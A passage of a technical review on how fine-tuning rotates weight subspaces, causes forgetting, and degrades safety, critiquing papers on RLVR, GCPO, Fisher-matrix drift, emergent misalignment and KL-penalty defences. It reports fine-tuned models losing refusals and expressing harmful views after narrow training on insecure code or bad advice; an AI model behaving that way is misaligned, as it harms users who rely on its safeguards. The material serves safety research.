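The bound also covers only one small step. If every update could rotate a subspace by 16 degrees, six aligned updates could turn it 90 degrees, and training runs have hundreds or thousands of updates. The KL rose steadily in one of the paper's runs, which used DAPO (a variant of GRPO) without a KL penalty. So if the total rotation over a run is small, that must depend on how the updates combine.

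The bound does not distinguish RLVR from SFT, because an SFT step with the same KL obeys the same limit. Zhu and colleagues argue that policy-gradient training aims at a slightly improved version of the current policy, whereas SFT pulls the model towards outside data that may be far from that policy. For runs with β = 0, their proof assumes that clipping keeps every probability ratio within the clipping range, which clipping does not guarantee.

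Their account of where the updates go also assumes that the leading singular directions have high curvature. A KL budget permits longer steps where curvature is low, so updates would tend to avoid those directions. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) partly supports this. In the first attention layer of three models, a block of leading singular directions made up 5% of the full block but held about 20% of the squared length of the gradients, four times its share, with the other 80% outside it.

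### How much RLVR and SFT rotate the weights

Zhu and colleagues compared published checkpoints with the models they started from. In Qwen3-8B, an SFT stage rotated the principal subspaces much more than the RLVR stage that followed, and changed the singular values more. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed little rotation after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The comparison on Qwen3-14B is the best controlled, because SFT and RLVR started from the same base model and reached similar mathematics scores. SFT again rotated the weights more. But models with similar scores can have different KL values, so the result does not show that RLVR rotates the weights less for the same amount of drift.

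The paper also reports small rotations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO and after SimPO, a preference-training method without a reference model. Both methods train on fixed data, so fresh samples from the current policy cannot explain these results. Small learning rates or short runs might explain the small rotations in all of these models.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* reports a different result.

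In this 2025 paper, the angle curves for SFT and reinforcement learning overlapped, rising from about 25 to 30 degrees for the leading singular vectors towards 90 degrees for the smallest. Large angles are unsurprising among the smallest singular values, which tend to be close together. The overlap between the curves is harder to reconcile with the contrast on Qwen3-14B. Using reinforcement learning therefore doesn't guarantee that a run rotated the weights only slightly, but a trainer can check by comparing two checkpoints.

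### Which individual weights change

Zhu and colleagues also counted the weights whose stored value was the same before and after training. RLVR left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged across three checkpoints. For the Qwen3-14B pair, the figures were 68.3% with RLVR and 18.8% with SFT.

These counts depend heavily on rounding. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit storage format, a stored weight changes only if the change exceeds about 0.2% to 0.4% of its value. A change of 0.0001 therefore alters a weight of 0.01 but is lost to rounding on a weight of 0.1. When the team raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. The counts show that RLVR's changes were small compared with the weights, but they don't show that most weights played no part in learning.

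Rounding could also explain part of why the changed weights overlapped less than expected by chance with the "principal weights", and more than expected with weights near zero. The principal weights are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix. Larger weights need larger changes to survive rounding, so this pattern could appear even if the updates didn't favour particular weights. The paper treats rounding as something that amplifies a real bias in the updates, because the training software keeps its optimiser states in 32-bit precision.

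The team rotated or reordered parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base, without altering the model's outputs, to test whether the pretrained weights determine which positions change during training. After training, the changed positions in those two layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level. The overlap stayed high in the other layers.

The drop in overlap shows that the positions of the changes depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged, but it does not show that curvature is the reason. With plain gradient descent, rotating a matrix also rotates its gradient, so the same functional change alters different entries. Reordering attention heads moves the changes along with the heads. In both cases, the overlap would fall even if the model learned exactly the same thing.

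A more direct test trained only some of the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Weights trained | Share of linear-layer weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Non-principal or near zero | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

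In the one model tested, training the principal weights gave the lowest scores, but they were only about 1.5 points below those from training the other half of the weights, so the evidence is modest.

PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, provides another test because it starts its adapter from the leading singular directions of the weights. Zhu and colleagues tried three ranks and three learning rates for 200 steps. PiSSA had no clear advantage over LoRA, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early. They attribute this to the directions PiSSA starts from, but the two methods also take steps of different sizes. In the earlier toy model of LoRA, the factors start at a = 1 and b = 0, so a first Adam step that moves each factor by the learning rate changes their product by about the learning rate. If both factors started at 3, as they might in PiSSA, the same step would change the product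 by about six times the learning rate. Comparing the methods at the same KL per update would separate the effect of direction from that of step size.

### Rotation and lost generalisation

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) connects rotation to a loss of ability outside the training task. One of its tasks is a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test of generalisation.

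Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy under the changed rule peaked at SFT checkpoint 140, then declined up to the final checkpoint, 1,100, while its accuracy under the original rule kept rising. The decline did not show up in the loss on the training task. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy when it started from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, but it rarely beat the early peak.

To find out which part of the weight change mattered, Jin and colleagues replaced parts of the final matrices with their counterparts from the peak checkpoint. Restoring the singular values had almost no effect, but restoring the singular vectors lowered accuracy on the training task in both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. Restoring certain groups of singular vectors also recovered some generalisation in Llama, while Qwen's generalisation changed little. Jin and colleagues claim that rotation and generalisation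 are correlated, not that one causes the other.

The comparison between restoring the singular values and restoring the singular vectors is less informative than it seems. Fine-tuning changed the singular values by at most 0.005, so restoring the vectors restored almost the whole matrix. In the first row of the earlier two-by-two table, restoring the vectors removes about 90% of the weight change, while restoring the values removes about 1%. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that undoing most of the fine-tuning also undoes its effects.

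*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* intervenes during training instead. It adds

λ‖U₀ᵀ(W − W₀)V₀‖²

to the SFT loss, where W₀ is the pretrained matrix and U₀ and V₀ hold its 768 leading singular vectors on each side. The models trained on mathematics, and the scores below are averages over six tests of other abilities, including safety. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) is a rival method that weights each training token by its probability.

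| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT with the penalty | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 |

The penalty reduced rotation in all three models. It recovered about half of the loss in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a quarter in the smaller one, and average mathematics scores were slightly higher than with ordinary SFT. This is better evidence than the restoration experiment that rotation contributes to the loss, but the penalty also limits the size of the weight change. An equally strong penalty on a random block of the same size would show how much the choice of directions matters.

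Less internal movement does not always mean less forgetting. DFT preserved more of the other abilities than the penalty did in both Qwen models, even though it moved the internal activations further from those of the original model.

The penalty also covers less than its name suggests, because it applies only to changes that connect a protected input direction to a protected output direction. To first order, the full 768-dimensional subspace rotates because of changes that connect a protected direction to an unprotected one, which the penalty does not penalize. It directly restrains rotation only among the protected directions, but this is enough to reduce the angles of smaller subspaces within them. The paper's measurements by rank go up to 512 directions, so they don't include the full subspace.

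### Keeping updates out of the principal subspaces

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, constrain the weights directly because two updates with a similar KL can move them in very different directions. First they measure how much of each update touches the principal subspaces:

overlap = 1 − ‖(I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ)‖² / ‖ΔW‖².

Here U and V hold the k leading singular vectors of the pretrained m-by-n matrix. The calculation subtracts the overlap a random update would have, which is 1 − (1 − k/m)(1 − k/n).

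On average, 6.2% of the squared update overlapped these subspaces in Qwen3-8B and 2.3% in GLM4-9B. Yang and colleagues take this as agreement with earlier findings that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the leading directions, but these shares could still be far above chance. With k = 8, the value their training method uses, a random update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would overlap them by only 0.4%.

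The overlap also spiked at times, and repeated spikes often came before a fall in validation accuracy. To test for a causal link, the team took one GRPO update of Qwen3-8B on a tool-use task and rescaled its component in the principal subspaces, keeping the length of each layer's update fixed. Accuracy fell as that component grew, and rose above the original 56.9% when they removed it. Adding a component in the principal subspaces lowered accuracy much more than adding one in random subspaces. Three other combinations of model, task and checkpoint gave similar results.

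The intervention rules out the length of the update as the cause of the harm, but not its KL. A layer amplifies its leading directions most, so a change there may alter the outputs more than a change of equal length elsewhere. If so, the harm could come from a larger KL rather than from the rotation itself.

GCPO, the resulting training method, adds a LoRA-style update but removes every component along the eight leading input or output directions. Each layer then maps inputs along the eight input directions exactly as it did before training. This does not limit the KL, because real inputs also have components in other directions, and changes in earlier layers alter what later layers receive.

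GCPO scored highest in all six combinations of two models and three tasks, by 1.0 to 2.4 points over the best competitor. The test sets were very small, with 50 mathematics problems, 17 programming problems and 68 tool-use requests, so a single programming problem counts for almost 6 points. Averaging over three training seeds does not remove the uncertainty from having so few questions. Ordinary GRPO also ran at ten times the learning rate of the three other full-parameter methods, which may explain some of its instability.

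The same caution applies to the results on retained abilities. These are tool-use scores after training on mathematics alone:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 42.5 |
| GRPO on all weights | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| GRPO with LoRA | 56.7 | 43.1 |
| GCPO | 57.6 | 43.4 |

LoRA without any directional constraint already prevented the loss. The further gain from GCPO is smaller than one test question for both models.

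An ablation on GLM4-9B compared ways to restrain the updates. Mathematics accuracy was 72.3% with no constraint, 67.8% with KL regularisation, 71.1% with a penalty on overlap, and 74.6% with GCPO's hard constraint. The low score for KL regularisation may reflect a poor choice of β, so it does not show that every KL penalty is worse. Confining updates to the principal subspaces reduced accuracy to 62.6%, below the untrained model's 66.5%.

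### New leading directions created by LoRA

A principal subspace can change even if none of its original directions turn. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.5 and a hundred more near 0.1. Training adds a change of size 0.7 along an equal mixture of the hundred weak directions. This creates a singular value of about 0.8, which is now the second largest. The two original leading directions are unchanged, but the largest principal angle for k = 2 is 90 degrees. A constraint like GCPO's that protected only those two directions would allow this change.

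Reece Shuttleworth and co-authors described such additions in 2024 and named them intruder dimensions. An intruder dimension is a leading singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the pretrained matrix's singular vectors. In the example, the new vector has a cosine of 0.1 with each of the hundred weak directions. Shuttleworth and co-authors found intruder dimensions in models fine-tuned with LoRA but not in fully fine-tuned models, even when both did equally well on the new task.

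They also tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by shrinking the corresponding singular values after training. The models recovered some of their ability to predict pretraining text and lost little performance on the new task. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the forgetting is tied to those particular directions, although shrinking the values also makes the total weight change smaller.

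To check for intruder dimensions, a trainer can compare each original leading singular vector with all the new ones. If the original vector closely matches a new one with a lower rank, a new direction now ranks above it. If it has no close match, it has rotated or mixed with others.

### Whether rotation causes the loss

Rotation alone is not enough to cause forgetting, because coordinated rotations of the value and output matrices leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Nor is rotation necessary, since doubling one singular value rotates nothing but can change the outputs greatly. The harm from a rotation must depend on how it changes the model's responses to real inputs, which principal angles do not measure.

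The interventions make it plausible that changes in the leading directions do more damage than other changes of the same size, but none of them holds the KL fixed while varying the rotation. A stronger test would train two models to the same task score and the same KL from the original model on a broad set of prompts, with a large rotation in only one of them. If the model with the large rotation forgot more, principal angles would show a risk of forgetting that the measured KL did not.

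## Why safety behaviour can degrade along directions that looked harmless

Rotating the Fisher matrix F changes the KL divergence that a given weight change produces, whereas rotated singular vectors do not always change a model's behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights, and F, computed on requests the model should refuse, has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01. For a step of length 1 along the flat direction, the quadratic approximation gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.01, or 0.005 nats. If the eigenvectors turn by an angle φ and the eigenvalues stay the same, the same step has a component of sin φ along the steep direction, and the approximation gives ½(100 sin²φ + 0.01 cos²φ).

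| Rotation of the eigenvectors | Quadratic value of the same step, nats |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.005 |
| 1° | 0.020 |
| 5° | 0.38 |
| 10° | 1.5 |
| 30° | 12.5 |

These KL values are for a step taken after the rotation. If the eigenvectors instead turned steadily from 0 to 10 degrees during the step, and the logits were linear, KL(old‖new) would be 0.26 nats and KL(new‖old) would be 0.76 nats. Both are still far above the 0.005 nats predicted from F at the start.

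A trainer who computes F once and avoids its steep directions could therefore damage safety behaviour while the quadratic estimate stays low. Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how ordinary fine-tuning causes this kind of damage. But in their main theorems the steep directions stay fixed and the training path bends towards them, which is a different mechanism from the one in the table.

### The random-update argument

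The theory measures safety on a distribution of prompts and ideal responses, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. The safety loss is the fall in the average log-probability of those responses. Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model already produces exactly the ideal distribution, which makes the loss equal to KL(reference‖policy) on the safety prompts. Without this assumption, the loss can have a term linear in the weight change, and fine-tuning can improve safety. An appendix weakens the assumption to the quadratic lower bound that the theorems need.

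They then consider a random update. In a model with n weights, a random direction has on average d/n of its squared length in any given d-dimensional subspace. For 1.7 billion weights and a safety-sensitive subspace of 1,000 dimensions, that is about six ten-millionths. If F had an eigenvalue of 100 in each of those dimensions and zero elsewhere, a random step of length 1 would produce a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats, compared with 50 nats for a step of the same length inside the subspace. By this argument, training on an unrelated task should be safe.

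Experience contradicts this. In one study the paper cites, fewer than 100 steps of training on standard instruction data sharply reduced refusals in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The simplest explanation is that real gradients are not random and overlap with the safety-sensitive subspace from the start. Springer and colleagues consider that case straightforward and instead study training whose initial gradient almost entirely avoids the subspace.

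### How the path bends

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and P the projection onto the safety-sensitive subspace. The theory has three conditions, which together form the "Alignment Instability Condition":

- Low rank: the d leading eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε.
- Initial orthogonality: the gradient's component in the subspace, ‖Pg‖, is at most ε.
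- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ is at least γ.

The third condition produces the drift. If t is the learning rate times the number of very small gradient steps, the weight change is

Δθ = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

The first term has almost no component in the subspace. The second arises because moving along −g changes the gradient, and the new gradient can point into the subspace.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. The safety loss is ½ × 100 × y², so it is flat in x and steep in y. The training loss is −x − 0.1xy, so at first only raising x reduces it. Once x has grown, raising y reduces it too, and y grows as about 0.05t², where t is training time. The safety loss then grows as about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

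In general, the drift measured with F is at least γt²/2 − εt, up to cubic terms. Half the square of this drift gives a safety loss of about γ²t⁴/8. The paper gives the order as λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes the eigenvalues of F, and the proof ends with γ²t⁴.

The drift bound is informative only after t = 2ε/γ. Before then, the bound is negative, so any drift satisfies it. The proof also multiplies ε by the square root of F's largest eigenvalue, a factor missing from the theorem. This factor can make the bound informative much later. In the example, γ is 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 100. If the initial gradient also pushes y the wrong way with strength 0.01, then y is about −0.01t + 0.05t² and returns to zero at t = 0.2, which is ten times 2ε/γ. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, this takes 2,000 steps of plain gradient descent.

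A quartic loss also starts slowly. Halfway through a run it has reached a sixteenth of its final value, while the quadratic loss from an immediate overlap has reached a quarter. The theory could explain damage that appears late, but it does not explain well the loss of refusals within five gradient steps, which the paper also cites.

### Where the proof falls short

The proof works in the neighbourhood where the KL is approximately quadratic, and the Taylor error there is cubic in the distance moved. Distance grows in proportion to t, so the lower bound on the safety loss is γ²t⁴/8 minus a term of order t³. For small t, the cubic term is larger. If it were 0.1t³ in the example, the bound would be negative until t = 0.8. The proof therefore does not show that the loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ from the start of training.

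It can also be false. Suppose two models each start with equal probabilities of refusing and complying, but their refusal logits depend differently on the weights. The logit is 20y in model A and 20(y − 0.05x²) in model B. Both models have the same F at the start, with eigenvalues of 100 for y and 0 for x, and both meet all three conditions with γ = 1.

| t | γ²t⁴/8 | KL(old‖new), model A | KL(old‖new), model B |
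|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | below 0.00000001 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.0000008 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.0002 |

In model B, the steep direction turns as x grows, and the change in x almost exactly cancels the effect of the change in y. The safety loss then grows as t⁸. If the minus sign were a plus, the logit would move about twice as far as in model A.

Suppose the trainer projects the steep component out of every update, so that y stays at zero. This protects model A completely, and the drift theorem no longer applies because the weights never enter the original subspace. But in model B the logit becomes −x², and the KL reaches 0.12 nats at t = 1 and 1.3 at t = 2. The projection causes this damage, which is almost the same as the damage it prevents in model A, so whether a fixed projection helps depends on how F rotates.

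Springer and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier arguments to treating the Fisher matrix F as static, but their own main theorems use F at the starting weights. In an appendix, they allow F to rotate and call the effect a lower-order correction. However, the correction subtracts ρt² from γt²/2, where ρ reflects the speed of the rotation, so both terms are of the same order. They require γ > ρ, but the difference is positive only if γ > 2ρ. The appendix shows that the drift bound can hold under some rotation, but it does not prove that rotation turns harmless directions into harmful ones.

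The degradation, which the paper calls "structurally inevitable", would at most be inevitable once the coupling is strong enough and the remaining terms are small enough. Whether real models meet those conditions is an empirical question.

### The experiments on Qwen3 and LLaMA

The experiments test the low-rank condition and the predictive value of overlap with F. To check the rank, Springer and colleagues took gradients on 100 safe completions and used a random projection to compress them to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. The eigenvalues of the resulting F fell off sharply. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has a rank of at most 100, so most of its 4,096 eigenvalues would be zero for any model, and only the decay among the largest 100 is evidence of low rank.

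They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A judge model scored the responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3, all weights | LLaMA, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Instructions, 100 random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
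| Grade-school mathematics, 100 random | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Instructions, 100 selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

According to the paper, all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LLaMA scores with LoRA are 1.10, below the model's 1.11 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same 100 mathematics problems did serious damage to Qwen3's safety but little to LLaMA's, so the training data alone does not determine the risk.

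The overlap score is ΔWᵀFΔW for each weight matrix, after the random projection, with F from the starting model. It is the ordinary quadratic approximation without the factor of ½ or the interactions between matrices. In full fine-tuning, the bad-advice and harmful datasets had higher scores than the benign ones. The selected instructions' scores did not stand out, although they were among the more harmful datasets for both models. The paper describes overlap as low for the benign group, which includes the mathematics problems that raised Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42.

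Because of the random projection, even a weight change exactly orthogonal to every safety gradient also gets a positive score, about the same as one whose cosine with those gradients is 1/64. This false overlap grows with the squared length of the weight change, so the score may partly measure how far the weights moved. Comparing the score with that length alone would show whether it does.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested: intruder dimensions may make the original F unreliable, or curvature coupling may matter more under LoRA.

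They also did not measure γ, how F rotates, or how the safety loss grows over time. Even the overlap score's successes support the static quadratic approximation, not the theory of bending paths. The paper describes the necessary curvature calculation as requiring too much computation to be practical, but computing γ requires only the vector Hg, not all of H. The difference between the gradients before and after one small step gives Hg, up to sign and scale. Averaging the squared inner products of Hg with each safety gradient then gives roughly γ². Testing the growth law would require only measuring the KL on safety prompts at several early checkpoints. With plain gradient descent, doubling the number of steps should multiply the KL by about 4 if the overlap is immediate and by about 16 if it comes only from bending.

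### Abrupt turns and late misalignment

The bad-advice datasets come from research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Jan Betley and co-authors first reported it in 2025, after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to express harmful views in ordinary conversation. Later that year, Edward Turner and co-authors reproduced the effect with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, whose weight change is one output vector times one input vector. They reported a sharp transition in which the adapter's direction turned abruptly.

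Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. At each step they subtracted the adapter vector's values five steps earlier and five steps later from its current value, and computed the cosine between the two differences. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. The cosine peaked suddenly near step 200, so they did see something like the reported turn, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, as they alternated safe and risky advice, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

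This failure to replicate is useful but not conclusive. Rao and colleagues compare a peak from a rank-1 adapter run with a misalignment curve from the rank-32 setting. Their results also depended heavily on the data. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and protect it from later risky advice, but most of this effect disappeared once safe and risky answers had similar lengths.

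An adapter's turn also differs from a rotation of F, because it shows that the training path changed direction but not that the steep directions moved. The theory of bending paths doesn't predict an abrupt turn either. In the earlier example, the path turns smoothly, by about 6 degrees per unit of t.

There is stronger evidence that misalignment appears late than that it appears suddenly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned than their secure-code copies under both random seeds. In the seven runs with a significant effect, the model had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint without a significant effect. The larger of the two models, DeepSeek-V3.1, was still safe at step 8 of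 40 in both runs.

A smooth process could also produce this delay. In one of the DeepSeek runs, the final gap in alignment was 3.06 points on a ten-point scale. At step 8, the gap would have been 0.12 points if it had grown as t², or 0.005 points if it had grown as t⁴. Either would be hard to detect, so a late onset does not distinguish bending from an overlap that existed from the start.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) gives some reason to doubt initial orthogonality for this kind of data. After narrow fine-tuning, the changes in a model's internal activations on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the evaluation prompts. This evidence is indirect because it concerns activations after training, while the orthogonality condition concerns gradients at the start.

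### Penalising the KL on the training data

A KL penalty needs no stored F, so it can respond to both bending and rotation. The behaviour it protects depends on the prompts used to compute it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data, with a coefficient of 0.1. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The run is meant to teach bad answers within the training domain.

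| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

General misalignment fell by at least 90% in every case, but the intended behaviour also fell, by 31% to 62%. Each figure comes from a single run. Early stopping may achieve a similar result with less compute. Schreiber and Goldstein used it to avoid misalignment while keeping most of the task performance, though the two groups used different models and measures.

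The penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied. On arithmetic with swapped operators, where a plus sign might mean multiplication, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the penalised model stayed at 0% to 1%. On questions in Faroese, the penalised model scored slightly higher than the unpenalised one, at 44.6% against 41.6%. In GRPO training on grade-school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, a difference of three problems in a test set of 100.

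The coefficient alone doesn't explain the complete failure on swapped operators. Suppose the loss and the penalty are averaged over the same tokens, and the correct token is always the training target. With a KL(reference‖policy) penalty, that token's probability at the optimum is at least 0.91. With KL(policy‖reference), even a token with a reference probability of one in a million would reach about 0.69. The penalty may therefore have been stronger than it looks, for example because the code summed the KL over tokens but averaged the loss.

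### Penalising the KL on safety data

Moving the penalty to safety prompts removes much of the direct conflict with the task. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a gradient from a small set of safety examples to each update. With ten examples, a KL loss towards the original model gave a harmfulness score of 4.6, compared with 31.5 for ordinary SFT. SFT needed at least 100 examples to match the KL result. KL needs fewer examples because it trains each token on the original model's whole distribution instead of one correct answer. With 20 examples, the harmfulness score was 3.5 and task accuracy was 94.0%. Giving the safety gradient too much weight reduced task performance and improved safety little further.

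Models A and B show why such a penalty can work better than a fixed Fisher matrix. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes in y, would protect model A but push model B towards the harmful path where y stays at zero. A KL penalty on the refusal would restrain model A and barely constrain model B.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared both types of method on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Dark experience replay gave the best balance of safety and task performance. It stores examples with the original model's outputs and trains the new model to keep matching them. The method did better than elastic weight consolidation and stayed robust when much of the training data was harmful. These results are consistent with an advantage for matching outputs, but the methods also differ in other ways.

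Other designs concentrate the penalty where harm seems likely. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies it only to safety-related tokens, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) raises its weight when a separate critic predicts harm. Both depend on recognising the danger, which is difficult in emergent misalignment because the model may misbehave on questions unrelated to the training data.

The penalty prompts should therefore vary in task as well as topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad answers in 12 combinations of three topics and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to other topics within the same task than to other tasks. However, training on good answers from almost any combination removed most of the misalignment, so penalty prompts may not have to match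 the training data closely. Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not a KL penalty.

Even a well-targeted constraint can become less effective over a long training run. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) identified internal features that cause misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added a penalty for strengthening them during fine-tuning. The penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six domains, with a 4% relative loss on the intended task, which the paper reports as a better trade-off than KL regularisation. With prolonged training, however, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. Features chosen before training have the same weakness as an F computed before training, because further training can produce the same behaviour through changes that neither one penalises.

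A KL penalty would detect the changed answers however they came about, but only on the prompts it covers and only while it is active. Kaczér and colleagues report that Anna Soligo and co-authors suppressed emergent misalignment with KL regularisation, but that a little further training without the penalty brought it back. A model that passed its safety tests after training with a KL penalty therefore needs to be tested again after any later fine-tuning without one.

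## Checking a training run

A trainer should choose the order of the KL arguments, the prompt sets and the KL budget before seeing the results, because someone who decides afterwards how much drift is too much can justify almost any checkpoint. Most later checks need only log-probabilities from the old and new models, so they take little compute compared with training. Some are supported by evidence from language models, though often for weight changes other than fine-tuning, while others have only mathematical support.

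### Before training

KL(policy‖reference) is better for detecting new behaviour, and KL(reference‖policy) is better for detecting the loss of old behaviour. Measuring both is practical because only the policy needs to generate new responses for each checkpoint, while the reference's responses can be generated once and reused.

A run needs at least three prompt sets: the training task, unrelated ordinary requests, and requests that test the behaviour to preserve. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) used such a split, with 330 harmful instructions, 200 task examples and 200 general ones. It compared the base and fine-tuned models by the correlation between their losses. That correlation would stay at 1 if every loss rose by the same amount, but the KL on each set would show the change. Each set also needs its own budget, because Springer and colleagues treat refusal,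 medical accuracy and factual correctness as skills that can degrade independently.

The safety prompts should be run with the system prompts that users will encounter, and also with no system prompt. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of chat models and measured how often they still refused harmful requests. Removing the default system prompt lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's average safety margin under this noise from 74 to 21 points out of 100. Results on jailbreak prompts written for the original model need more caution. Small weight changes often stopped these prompts from working, so a fine-tuned model can resist them without being any safer against new ones.

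Pinsker's inequality gives one way to set a KL budget. Averaged over the prompts, the probability of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2), with the KL in nats per response. To guarantee that refusals fall by no more than 5 percentage points, a trainer would therefore have to keep the KL at or below 0.005 nats. For a 1,000-token response, that is 0.000005 nats per token, which is too strict for most useful fine-tuning.

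It is also below the numerical noise of ordinary inference software. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) reports an apparent KL of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token sequence when one unchanged model was run with different GPU routines, which add numbers in different orders. Both models should therefore run on the same routines, preferably in 32-bit precision.

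A KL budget for the first few tokens is more realistic. If the first ten tokens determine whether the model refuses, the KL of those ten tokens is enough to bound the change in the refusal rate with Pinsker's inequality. This check misses responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, so it can't replace reading full responses.

### Predicted and measured KL

During training, the trainer measures the KL at regular intervals on prompts and responses that played no part in the updates. Comparing it with the quadratic prediction then shows whether the approximation still holds. The prediction does not require the whole Fisher matrix:

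1. Sample responses from the old model.
2. For each response, compute the gradient g of its log-probability at the old weights.
3. Multiply g by the weight change Δθ, square the result and halve it.
4. Average over responses, and compare the result with KL(old‖new) per response on the same text.

Lu and Ni tested predictions of this kind on quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits and so changes each one slightly. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, computing gradients on 256 sequences took 8 minutes on one GPU. Measuring the KL of six altered models took 8.7 minutes, or about a minute and a half each. A direct measurement is therefore faster than a prediction, and predictions are mainly useful for finding out why a KL is larger than expected.

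When rounding errors changed Mistral's weights, the measured KL was 1.03 to 1.12 times the predicted value. That range is not a standard for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning's weight changes follow gradients. In their fine-tuning comparison, Melo and colleagues tested only whether the predictions ranked updates correctly.

The prediction itself can be wrong for three reasons that have nothing to do with higher-order terms.

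- A few responses can dominate the average. On Qwen3-8B, the ratio of measured to predicted KL ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 across three sets of samples, and the top 5% of sequences supplied up to 24% of the prediction.
- Gradients in 16-bit precision can be badly inaccurate. Errors in a few sequences made some predictions about four times too high, and 32-bit arithmetic in the lower half of the backward pass removed most of the error.
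- Keeping only the diagonal of F ignores weight changes that reinforce one another. On Qwen3-32B, this made the prediction for 4-bit weights about five times too low, and nearly all of the error came from one matrix. Fine-tuning moves many weights together along a gradient, so it probably produces such alignment more often than rounding does.

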